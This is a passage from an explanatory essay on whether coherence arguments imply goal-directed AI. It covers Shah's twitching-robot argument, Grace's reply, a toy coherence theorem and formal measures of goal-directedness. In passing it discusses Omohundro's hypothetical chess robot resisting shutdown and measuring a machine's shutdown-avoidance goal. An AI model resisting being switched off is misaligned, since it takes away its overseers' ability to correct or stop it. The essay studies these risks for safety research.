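- 4 + 28 = 32 if it makes the first two
- 6 + 27 = 33 if it makes all three.

The program does best by going round the full circle, and by its own standards it loses nothing.

Now suppose the program's utility depends only on what it holds at the end, and always increases with money. No such utility function makes the full circle of trades optimal, because refusing every trade leaves the program with the same apple and more money. Both conditions are needed. If utility still depended only on final holdings but didn't have to increase with money, a function that ranked an apple and exactly 27 pennies highest would make the trades optimal again.

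Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates Shah's point with a traveller who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come back. The traveller wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come home, so the airline would be wrong to claim it had pumped them for money. Omohundro's driver, who goes round in circles, may similarly enjoy the drive.

A utility function over final states cannot express what the traveller wants if the trip leaves no trace that matters to them. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, gives the clearer example of an author who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment does not contain enough information to settle whether the author has succeeded, because people can lose or fake the records.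 Ngo broadly agrees with Shah, although he later said he was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherence he had used, one over states and one over histories. Utility functions over states cannot express some ordinary goals, but if we allow utility functions over whole histories, every behaviour maximises one.

### How finely to describe an outcome

Philosophers had already met this problem when asking how finely to describe outcomes. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest two desserts and keeps the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. These choices look circular until we include politeness in the description of the outcomes. Taking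 the big apple and leaving the host the small one is then a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving an orange.

The guest seems perfectly rational, so we should sometimes allow such redescriptions. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome asked where this would end. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed home after someone offered him mountaineering, but not if the offer had been Rome. If we count these as two different ways of staying home, his preferences are no longer circular:

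home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering.

But we can split any outcome this way, according to which other options were available. If we allow every such split, transitivity no longer rules anything out.

Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) argued that nobody's behaviour could reveal intransitive preferences. Suppose someone chooses X over Y, then Y over Z, then Z over X. They make these choices at three different times, so the Y they take the second time is not quite the same as the Y they turned down the first time. One comment on Shah's essay recommends Dreier's paper as a more in-depth version of the essay's argument.

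Broome proposed two ways to restore the axiom. We could treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could distinguish outcomes however we like, but require the agent to be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in such a way. If fear of looking like a coward does not make the preference rational, then Maurice's two ways of staying home are either the same outcome or equally good ones, and his preferences are circular again.

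Either remedy requires a judgment about which differences are worth caring about. This is awkward for decision theorists who follow David Hume in thinking that a preference can be irrational only in combination with other preferences or a false belief. Broome concluded that they must either give up this view or accept that rationality allows any pattern of choices.

Dreier tried to defend the Humean view by asking what Maurice cares about. If Maurice cares that staying home would mean turning down mountaineering in particular, his choices are rational. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences form a circle, or had noticed but didn't care, they are irrational. In Mamou's account, the test is whether Maurice prefers "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, a choice he could never face.

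Mamou objects that some reasonable people would fail this test. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice but for a different reason. She loves skiing and prefers it to staying home, but visiting Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed home. She does not prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, so she fails, although her reasons seem as good as Maurice's. Mamou concludes that decision theory presupposes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent, so we cannot use it to judge whether a description is legitimate.

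### Conditions that rule out some behaviour

Critics of Shah have often accepted his logic. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. To find such a connection, we have to restrict which utility functions count or learn more about the agent than its observed behaviour.

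Restricting utility functions to states helps only if we describe the states coarsely. Ngo points out that the world never returns to exactly the same state. When the household program gets its apple back, the program is slightly older and remembers the trades, so a utility function over exact states can treat having the apple again as a new outcome. Shah also doubted that the restriction would save the argument unless the states included only the features humans care about.

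A reader of Ngo's essay suggested grouping histories if the difference between them would not matter to any process that shapes agents, such as human design or natural selection. Nobody is likely to care whether a robot twitches in one random pattern or another, so both patterns would belong to the same group, and no utility function over groups could favour the one the robot actually follows. This is close to Broome's first remedy, but it depends on which differences would in fact matter to designers or affect natural selection, whereas Broome's depends on which differences it is rational to care about.

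Knowing what the agent would do in other situations also helps, but less than one might expect, because Shah's function already covers what the agent would do after every history it might face. It does not cover the agent's choices between arbitrary lotteries over those histories. Suppose an agent prefers history x to y, but prefers an even chance of y or z to an even chance of x or z. These preferences violate independence, so no utility function over histories fits them, however detailed the histories are.

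But a complete history includes the offers the agent received. If a history x includes the fact that someone offered x for certain, the agent cannot also get x from a lottery. As with Maurice, we would need to know about a choice the agent can never face. In an exchange with one critic, Shah accepted that the claim that an agent maximises expected utility has content if we know enough about its counterfactual behaviour. But he asked how we could know this about a system if we have been told only that it is intelligent.

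We could also count only simple utility functions. Shah's function for the button machine has to specify the right press after each of seven histories. With 300 steps there would be about 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, histories, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store the table. Shah expects that an agent with an explicit utility function will usually be goal-directed, because the function has to be fairly simple.

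But simplicity does not exclude all of his examples. "One point for every action that starts with A" is a very short utility function. A random number generator connected to a robot's motors is a simple machine, even though a utility function that picks out its exact twitches would be very long. Someone who relies on simplicity therefore has to say whether the utility function or the machine must be simple, and still needs a reason to exclude the agent that chooses by first letter.

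### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove a result for agents that value only the state of the world at a final time T. At each step before then, the agent takes an action that can depend on the time and the current state. The current state and the action determine the next state, without randomness. If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal, so they treat that case as trivial.

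A policy has an *inconsistent revealed preference* between states A and B if the agent could move to either one from two different states at the same time, and moves to A from one of them and to B from the other. The theorem makes two claims:

1. Some policies are not optimal for any values over final states, unless all the values are equal.
2. These are exactly the policies that have inconsistent revealed preferences between all final states, either directly or through a chain of other final states.

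Suppose the household program can swap its fruit for any other kind, free of charge, every morning for a week, and always keeps what it has. When it keeps an apple, it could have had a pear or a quince, so an apple must be at least as valuable as either. It also keeps a pear when it starts with a pear, and a quince when it starts with a quince, so all three must be equally valuable. The same is true if it always swaps an apple for a quince, a quince for a pear and a pear for an apple.

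The general proof works backwards from the end.

1. Let V(S, t) be the value of being in state S at time t. At the final time, this is the value of the state itself. At any earlier time, it is the highest value the agent can reach at the next step, so V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1) over the states S′ that it can reach from S.
2. An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest V it can reach. If it moves to A when it could have moved to B, then V(A, t) ≥ V(B, t). If it moves to B from another state when it could have moved to A, then V(B, t) ≥ V(A, t). The two values must therefore be equal.
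3. V(A, t) is the value of the final state that the policy reaches from A, and V(B, t) is the value of the one it reaches from B. These two final states must also be equally valuable.
4. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, they must all have the same value.

If no chain connects them all, the final states fall into at least two groups. We can then rank the groups by how the policy chooses between them, which gives unequal values that make the policy optimal.

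Wentworth and Lorell describe the lack of earlier rewards as "load-bearing". If we could choose those rewards freely, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding its actions enough to outweigh everything later. Excluding equal values also matters because, as Ngo notes, an agent indifferent between all states can do anything without being incoherent. The result extends to approximately optimal policies, but the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about which state it is in.

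Whether the theorem rules out a policy also depends on what the final state records. In the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, one commenter imagined a building with a front door and a side door that both lead to the same two prize rooms. A policy that goes to room A from the front door and room B from the side door has an inconsistent revealed preference between the rooms. But if the final state records which door the agent used, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different states, and the policy can be optimal for some set of unequal values. More generally, the theorem rules out no policies if the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths lead to the same state. Wentworth accepted this as technically correct.

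Another commenter thought this rarely matters in practice. In principle, a preference for never using one's little finger could be a preference about the exact speeds of air molecules in 2050, since the laws of physics preserve information about whether the finger was used. But nobody could measure that information, and as far as anyone can tell, different paths often lead to the same result.

The theorem does not support premise 1, because it does not show that agents lose anything by following the policies it excludes. It assumes values over final states and identifies which policies are optimal given those values. As a commenter objected, coherence theorems usually start from preferences and derive the utilities. An agent with preferential gaps between all three fruits could keep whichever fruit it had every morning without losing anything it values.

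### Why an agent would care about final states

Wentworth and Lorell think people who object that anything can be modelled as a utility maximiser usually misunderstand coherence. In their view, the question is whether a system maximises utility over some specific things. They make an exception for Shah, who they say knew that his claim was misleading in isolation but used it to make a different point.

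Shah argues that we need a reason to expect advanced agents to have utility functions over those specific things. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to whatever outcomes we choose, so it gives us no reason to choose states. Shah thinks there may be other reasons, such as people wanting to build agents with goals, and some of his critics argue that training favours agents that care about outcomes. But he says that once we have such a reason, we can already conclude that the agent will be goal-directed, without a coherence argument.

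In the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth answers that a system which makes and carries out long-term plans must approximately maximise a utility function over things far away from it. He thinks that for most other systems, any utility function that fits their behaviour will mostly concern details close to the system. This makes the debate more concrete, because we can ask whether people will build systems that make long-term plans. The commenter he was answering was still not convinced that a system with long-term preferences about some resource would try to get as much of it as possible.

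One reviewer of Shah's essay thought Yudkowsky meant only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must maximise expected utility. That claim is compatible with Shah's argument, but it is not enough to derive premise 4 from premise 1. The money pumps behind premise 1 produce a loss only if the agent cares about ending up with more of something, such as fruit or pennies. If we restrict outcomes to such things throughout, the argument covers only agents that already care about what they end up with, but if we allow any outcomes, it also covers the twitching robot, and premise 4 is false.

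## What counts as goal-directed behaviour

Shah's objection to premise 4 works only if a twitching robot is not goal-directed. Few people would say that it is, but the definitions in use exclude it for different reasons, and they disagree about less obvious cases. We can test them on five systems:

- a robot that twitches at random
- an agent that always picks whichever option has the label A
- a thermostat that turns the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C
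- a chess program that searches through possible moves and replies
- a route planner that finds the fastest way between two places and shows it to a driver.

### Behaviour in new circumstances

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) compares two programs that play perfect noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the other looks up each position in a table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program then plays the new game perfectly, but the second keeps making the old moves and loses to almost anyone.

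He suggests that an agent is goal-directed if some goal lets us predict what it will do in new circumstances, by working out what would best achieve that goal. Arguments about dangerous AI need a property like this. When Omohundro predicts that a chess robot will resist being switched off, he uses the robot's goal to predict its behaviour in a situation it has never faced.

A reader objected that someone must have worked out the winning moves to fill in the table. Shah agreed that those moves were chosen to serve a goal, but said the program itself need not have that goal. A bottle cap likewise serves its maker's purpose without having one of its own.

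The agent that always picks A is harder to exclude, because "pick A" predicts its behaviour in any new situation that has labels. Shah says he does not count this as a goal, and admits he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory. One commenter proposed ruling out goals that depend on how the agent represents its options, such as the names it uses for them. That would rule out goals based on labels inside a program, but if the labels are stickers on real boxes, preferring boxes marked A looks much like preferring red boxes.

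Grace defines goal-directed behaviour as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Taken literally, this is a demanding definition. The thermostat has only one way of making a warm room more likely, and it will not shut an open window. The agent that picks A will not stop someone from peeling off the labels, although an agent that wanted to go on picking A would. Fernandez similarly distinguishes between a robot that just twitches and one that wants to twitch for as long as possible, and only the second would have a reason to protect itself.

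Grace takes Shah's use of "goal-directed" to include gathering resources, whereas Shah treats gathering resources as a consequence of having goals. It is better to keep it out of the definition. Otherwise it would be trivial that goal-directed agents gather resources, but premise 4 would be much harder to establish.

### Goals as the best way to predict a system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system if doing so helps us predict it. He calls this approach the intentional stance and contrasts it with the physical stance, in which we predict a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

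*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions of three systems. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why its path is a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, a physical description of its network would be a vast list of numbers that look arbitrary, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

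Fernandez used this idea to reply to Shah. Every system maximises some utility function, but modelling most systems that way doesn't help predict them. He proposed that a system *seems* goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser, and that it *is* goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modelling it that way.

To predict a robot that makes the same twitch over and over, we could write a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly. A program that models the whole world and finds the action that maximises a utility function tailored to the robot's twitches would be longer and no more accurate. Most of us can predict a chess program's moves better by asking what we would play if we wanted to win than by working through its code by hand.

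The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, though Fernandez points out that changing the language adds at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for a complicated system, but it could determine whether a thermostat counts as goal-directed.

Shah replied that the first version of the proposal "proves too much" if used to argue that AI is dangerous. Many people can best predict their laptop by supposing that it has a goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another commenter answered that a definition should count mice as agents without implying that they are dangerous, and that the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser our best model describes.

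Shah's laptop example also shows that "it has a goal" can mean either that we know too little about a system to have a better model of it, or that the goal predicts its behaviour very accurately. Only the second gives us much reason to trust predictions about situations we haven't seen. Another objection in the same discussion was that the definition gives little practical help, because to find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximiser, we would have to work out how it behaves, and by then we could check directly whether it deceives us.

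The table applies the three definitions to the five systems.

| System | Can we predict it in new circumstances from a goal? | Does it do whatever makes some outcome more likely? | Is a goal the best way to predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching robot | No | No | No |
| Always picks A | Only if "pick A" counts as a goal | No, it does not protect the labels | No, the rule is enough |
| Thermostat | Within a narrow range | By one means only | Borderline |
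| Chess program | Yes, within the game | Yes, within the game | Yes, for most observers |
| Route planner | Yes, for finding fast routes | For showing a fast route, not for arriving | Yes, for which route it shows |

The route planner finds another way if a road is closed, but if the driver ignores it and goes to the beach, it does nothing to get them to their original destination. We therefore have to say which outcome a system is directed towards, as the formal definitions do explicitly.

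### Weighing an agent against a device

Orseau and colleagues treat the question as a choice between two hypotheses. A *device* maps its inputs directly to actions, and an *agent* chooses actions that do well by some utility function, with occasional mistakes. We average over all the devices we are willing to consider, and over all the utility functions:

M_device = Σ w(d) × P(actions | device d)

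M_agent = Σ w(u) × P(actions | agent with utility function u)

The weights w say how plausible each device or utility function is before we see any behaviour. If we start by thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move. An agent could have one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. In the table below, a lower number means the hypothesis predicted the path better.

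| Path | −ln M_device | −ln M_agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 4 in a billion |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The slow route to the blue balloon counts as agent-like because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. A path that follows the walls counts as device-like because a simple rule about turning at walls predicts it better than the agent hypothesis does, even though we might say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls". The device hypothesis also predicts the random path slightly better, but neither hypothesis predicts it well.

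### Measuring how well a goal predicts actions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume that it is trying, with some level of competence, to maximise a given utility function. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a single choice, it compares the system with a noisy maximiser that takes action a with probability

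P_β(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b)), summing over all available actions b.

If β is 0, the noisy maximiser chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more reliably. We pick the β that predicts the system best and compare its predictions with chance:

MEG = the highest average, over all β, of ln P_β(action) − ln(1/n),

where n is the number of available actions and we take the average over the actions the system actually takes. The score is in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. For a series of choices, we add up the scores, and the noisy maximiser has to take later choices into account.

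Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and it heads for the cheese nine times out of ten. Let the cheese be worth 1 and its absence −1. The noisy maximiser heads for the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.9 when β = ln 3, or about 1.1. The score is therefore

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37 nats per choice.

Over ten choices, nine of them towards the cheese, this comes to 3.7 nats, so those choices are about 40 times as likely under the noisy maximiser as under chance. A mouse that heads for the cheese eight times out of ten scores 0.19 per choice, and one that always heads for it scores ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice. A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

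On MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, a thermostat that always makes the right choice between on and off scores ln 2, or 0.69, per choice. A chess program that always finds the only best move among 30 would score ln 30, or 3.4. The maximum score rises with the number of possible actions because succeeding by chance becomes less likely. But we can compute the chess program's score only if we know how good each move is, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be intractable for large problems.

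The measure of goal-directedness was tested on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as it was made to act at random more often. In a second test, the agent always played perfectly and the goal was enlarged from one square to as many as four. Its score for reaching the goal fell as the goal grew, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. But its score stayed high when measured against the utility function that best predicted its behaviour, because it always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it cared only about those.

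### The choice of utility functions

Both measures avoid Shah's problem only because someone has limited in advance what utility can depend on. For example, suppose we choose the two-button machine's policy by tossing coins. If utility can depend on the whole history of presses, Shah's function predicts all three presses exactly, and the policy gets the highest possible score, 3 × ln 2, or 2.08 nats. If utility can depend only on things outside the machine, the same policy scores 0, because the buttons do not affect those things.

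MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utility can depend on the system's own actions and the set of utility functions is rich enough. A robot that tosses a coin to choose each twitch scores 0 under every utility function if we know its policy. But if we have only watched one run, we can choose a utility function that rewards exactly the twitches we saw, and the robot then appears perfectly goal-directed.

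The same thing happens with the 100 random steps that Orseau and colleagues tested. Suppose we replace their four goals with one utility function for each possible sequence of 100 moves, which rewards following that sequence, and weight these functions equally. There are four possible moves at each step, so the agent hypothesis now gives every sequence a probability of 4⁻¹⁰⁰. The −ln of that is 138.6, which is lower than the device hypothesis's 141.64, so the probability that the triangle is an agent rises from 0.08 to about 0.95, even though the new agent hypothesis predicts no better than chance.

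One remedy is to give less weight to complicated utility functions. In their general theory, Orseau and colleagues weight each one by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. They warn that everything may still look like an agent under some weightings of devices, and suggest 2^−2ℓ as a correction. It takes about 200 bits to specify 100 random moves, so with that penalty the triangle would count as a device again. MacDermott and colleagues prefer another remedy, which is to leave the system's own actions out of the utility function.

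With the second remedy, we still have to choose which goal to measure. Suppose our A-picking agent chooses between an apple and a pear, and we attach the labels A and B at random. The agent gets the maximum score if we measure whether it pursues the label A, and zero if we measure whether it pursues apples. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, since a system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

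In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse approaching a piece of cheese wants that piece or any cheese, and whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so that a mouse trying to reach it would look the same as one wandering at random. They conclude from such problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

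Experiments can answer some of these questions. We can swap the cheese for another piece, or delay the meal, and see what the mouse does. The black hole is a harder case, but it shows only that we can't learn anything from behaviour about a goal that the system cannot fail to reach. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score describes how well a model fits a system. But once we have fixed the possible goals and the situations, whether one model predicts better than another is a factual question. If we are worried that a machine will stop people from switching it off, we can measure how well the goal of avoiding shutdown predicts what it does.

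### Goals, intelligence and planning

Calling an AI goal-directed tells us very little about how it will behave if our only reason is that we can't otherwise explain what it can do. We often explain impressive behaviour by supposing that something is trying to achieve it, so we easily assume that anything intelligent must have goals. Shah points out that we tend to drop such explanations once we understand how the behaviour comes about. For example, people used to explain the complexity of living things by an intelligent designer, but natural selection gave them a better way to predict it.

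Planning is also distinct from pursuing a goal. A system can pursue a goal without planning. AlphaGo's network, for example, can play Go at a high level by reacting to the board, without searching through future moves. A system can also plan without pursuing the outcome it plans for, as the route planner does. Shah says that searching for the action that scores best on some measure is neither necessary nor sufficient for being goal-directed. Many people have goals although their brains contain no explicit goal that they use to choose actions, and a program could search very hard for an action whose name begins with "A" without being goal-directed.

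In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, "goal-directed" can also describe agents that use a model to predict the results of their actions, as opposed to agents that act out of habit. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020) compares this usage with Shah's and finds that the two are linked but probably not the same.

The formal measures do not fully separate having a goal from being able to achieve it. A mouse that badly wants cheese but has a poor sense of smell might go the right way only six times out of ten. Its score would be 0.02 nats per choice, almost the same as that of a mouse with no interest in cheese. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two, which Rajcic and Søgaard describe. They test a system's abilities in controlled settings, work out the best it could do on a larger task with those abilities, and compare this with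 what it actually does. On such a measure, a weak chess player who tries hard would score higher than a grandmaster who isn't trying.

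## Whether coherence makes agents more goal-directed over time

Shah's twitching robot is a counterexample to premise 4, that every expected utility maximiser is goal-directed. A weaker claim could still give us reason to expect goal-directed AI. An agent may start out with goals that it pursues inconsistently, lose things as a result, and become more consistent. If consistent agents also pursue their goals more effectively, we can use coherence arguments to predict how agents are likely to change, even though these arguments rule out no behaviour. Grace defended this claim in a reply to Shah in March 2021.

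### Real preferences and apparent ones

Grace's first objection is that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, whereas we want to know what is probable. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, but knowing it is fair still tells us a lot about what to expect. Similarly, Shah's construction shows only that coherence alone never reduces the probability of any behaviour to zero.

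Shah's defenders could answer that if every agent already counts as coherent, no agent has anything to correct, and the probabilities stay as they were. Grace replies that finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour does not make it the agent's own. In her view, coherence arguments apply to behaviour in combination with the preferences and beliefs that the agent actually has. Put as premises, her argument runs:

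1. An agent's actual preferences can conflict even if its behaviour fits some utility function.
2. Such conflicts give the agent or its makers a reason to change it, or put it at a disadvantage against competitors.
3. Changes made for these reasons usually remove waste and leave the agent's aims much as they were.
4. An agent that wastes less pursues its aims more effectively.

It follows that agents with preferences are under some pressure to become more goal-directed.

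To illustrate the first premise, she imagines an assistant program that signs its owner up to a gym for $5 a week. The program then accepts an upgrade to $7 a week, which adds morning classes, and later a $1 discount in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for evenings only, when the original $5 membership had no such restriction.

If the program only wants to agree to whatever people offer it, it has succeeded. But suppose its choices come from wanting its owner to have a gym membership, preferably a better one, and money. Then the upgrade makes sense only if morning classes are worth at least $2 a week, and the discount makes sense only if they are worth no more than $1. The program is giving away money it wants its owner to have and getting nothing in return, so it has a reason to change how it chooses.

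Grace also compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the conversation. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, but we expect them to settle their argument eventually and drive off. She takes this as evidence that conflicts inside an agent are real and affect what it does later. Ngo objected that neither she nor anyone else has said what such internal preferences are.

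### What reform would change

Grace's example of a reform involves an agent that collects coloured balls and is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one. She does not explain how this could hurt the agent, but a trader could repeatedly give it a red ball for 15 blue ones and then take the red ball back for 10. The agent would lose 5 blue balls each round. If it started with 60, it would have 10 left after ten rounds, too few to get another red ball from this trader.

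Now suppose the agent settles on valuing a red ball at 12 blue ones. It will give at most 12 blue balls to get a red one and accept no fewer than 12 to part with one, so no cycle of buying and selling can leave it with fewer balls than it started with. It still wants balls of both colours, and it will now end up with more of them.

Grace thinks this is a much more likely result than an agent that wants one exact sequence of red and blue balls, or one that wants to ride a dolphin, though those agents would also be coherent. In a world with many balls but no dolphins, the agent that wants to ride a dolphin might do very little, so it could be more coherent than before but less goal-directed. Her conclusion therefore depends on reform leaving an agent's aims roughly unchanged. She expects AI systems with anything like preferences to start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points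 or clicks, and to become shrewder about getting them.

She expects less waste to mean more goal-directed behaviour because an agent that sometimes works for a result and sometimes against it affects the result less than one that consistently does either. If two people who want to drive to different places keep swapping the driver's seat, they will get less far in any direction than either would alone. A company that cycles through three chief executives will spend much of its effort introducing policies and cancelling them, even if none of the executives tries to thwart the others.

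An agent can trade in an odd pattern without having any internal conflict. It might value a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days. A trader could profit steadily from this, but the agent gets the red balls it wants on Tuesdays, so it has no reason of its own to change. Its owner may still want to change it. If the owner wouldn't give 13 blue balls for a red one and the agent gives 15 because it is Tuesday, together they could have done better. Grace thinks makers' incentives will often resemble the agent's own in this way, although she says she has thought through only the case in which the agent reforms itself.

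The agent with no settled price could also stop its losses without choosing a single value. It could buy red balls only for 10 blue ones or less, and sell them only for 15 or more. Between those prices it would have a preferential gap and keep whatever it has. No trader could pump it, but it would miss some bargains. If one trader sells red balls for 11 and another buys them for 14, an agent with a fixed value of 12 makes 3 blue balls on each red ball it buys and resells, while the agent with the gap makes nothing.

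It is less clear whether competition would also remove this kind of caution. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker argues that, because of competition, systems that control valuable resources tend not to let others pump those resources out of them. He sees no equally compelling reason for them to avoid preferences that depend on the path they took, such as preferring to keep whatever they already hold. The other speaker replies that he expects very capable AI systems not to pass up free valuables. Both could be right about different environments, since the cautious collector survives unless a competitor gains 3 balls on every bargain and uses them to crowd it out.

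### Whether an incoherent agent would want to change

In April 2021, Grace summarised the position on the AI Impacts website and listed four conditions for an agent to make itself coherent. The agent must be able to detect the problem, which may be hard if the problem is a logical relation among all its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough for the agent to prioritise the problem. It must be able to alter its own preferences. Finally, the prospect of loss must motivate it to become coherent, though it could instead conclude that the loss is good.

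The last condition sounds strange, but it matters because an incoherent agent has no neutral standard for judging its losses. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It is content to swap one apple for $2, and then the $2 for two apples. According to its own preferences, one apple is therefore as good as two, and repeating the swaps makes one as good as a thousand. The same problem affects everything the agent prices in dollars. A loaf of bread that it values at $2 is worth both one apple and two. If we point out that the agent is about to lose an apple for nothing, it could answer that it likes one apple as much as two. It would have as much reason to become less coherent as to become more coherent.

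People who discover that two of their valuations conflict usually treat one as a mistake and try to fix it, rather than deciding that everything is equally good. Grace concedes that it is unclear whether a truly incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards, but guesses that in practice such agents often do, in a way that depends on their design. For an AI system, this means that the second premise holds only if the system has some way of deciding which of its preferences to trust. The gym assistant, for instance, might give more weight to its owner's bank balance than to how attractive each offer looked at the time.

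### From weak goals to strong goals

When Grace published her essay, Shah replied that he had never meant to deny this part of the argument. He agreed that an agent that cares about reasonably simple things will do best by assigning them consistent values and maximising the total. He was disputing the claim that rationality requires a superintelligent system to care about things.

In the same discussion, Grace proposed a distinction that both accepted. An agent *weakly* has goals if it has some sort of drive towards something, at least sometimes, and *strongly* has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. The argument for dangerous AI therefore requires two steps, from intelligence to weak goals and from weak goals to strong goals. Coherence may help with the second. Shah said that the step to weak goals was relatively weak in the existing arguments, and that his essay had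 shown only that it doesn't follow from mathematics or logic.

Shah gave two examples of why the first step might fail. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that applies many rules written by specialists, would not care about anything. He also questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything. A later commenter disagreed, arguing that any system designed to do something must at least care about doing it, so GPT-3 cares about following its prompt. But in that sense a thermostat cares about the temperature, and it has no conflicting preferences to make coherent. Broadening the definition of weak goals therefore makes the first step easier to defend but the second harder.

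Grace pictured a gradient of goal-directedness with a force pulling agents towards the upper end. She thought the force probably vanishes at the bottom, where agents have no goals. She did not know whether it becomes substantial as soon as an agent has any goals, or stays weak until the agent is close to the top. Shah agreed with that description.

One commenter on Shah's essay had suggested a stronger version, in which an AI with even one goal-directed part will tend to become goal-directed throughout, because that part will purge the others. Shah thought this sounded right, but noted that a proof would need assumptions about the rest of the system to show that the goal-directed part wins. In the conflicted car, for example, both people have goals, but that doesn't tell us whether the stronger-willed one will take over, they will compromise on a lake in the mountains, or they will sit there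 all day.

### How strong the pressure is

Grace cites humans as evidence that the force cannot be overwhelming. People have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and still make choices in the Allais paradox that no utility function fits. She warns against reading too much into this, since well-designed computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution hundreds of thousands of years. A program that can edit itself might also be able to reform itself much more easily than a brain can. And people may have faced some pressure to *appear* incoherent, because hypocrisy can be useful to social animals.

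Another reader drew a different lesson from biology. Animals and people usually pursue several goals that they can't all maximise, and settle for some mixture. The most single-minded human behaviour, such as addiction or obsession, has not come to dominate. This is a reasonable point about what kinds of goals succeed, and it casts doubt on the idea that a coherent agent sacrifices everything to a single aim, but it doesn't count against coherence itself. Someone who wants some friendship, some money and some sleep, and benefits less from each additional bit of any of them, can be a perfect expected utility maximiser.

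A more serious difficulty is that reforming preferences may be harder than patching behaviour. If a particular money pump keeps costing an agent money, the agent can adopt a rule that blocks that pump and leave its preferences alone. The ball collector could refuse to sell a red ball for less than it paid. This rule ends its losses of 5 blue balls per round and removes most of the pressure on it to decide what a red ball is worth. Thornley's policy of never choosing something worse than an option one turned down earlier amounts to a general patch of this kind for agents with incomplete preferences.

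Patches like this limit what we can infer from seeing a system avoid losses. A collector with the resale rule and a collector with a fixed value of 12 both avoid losses to the trader, but only the second will look for someone who buys at 14. Grace's prediction that agents will become more goal-directed applies to those that repair the underlying preferences, and how many will do so depends on how varied their losses are. One rule is enough against one trader, but an agent that meets new kinds of trade every day would need a great many rules, and at some point it becomes easier to settle on a price.

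### Training as a source of goals

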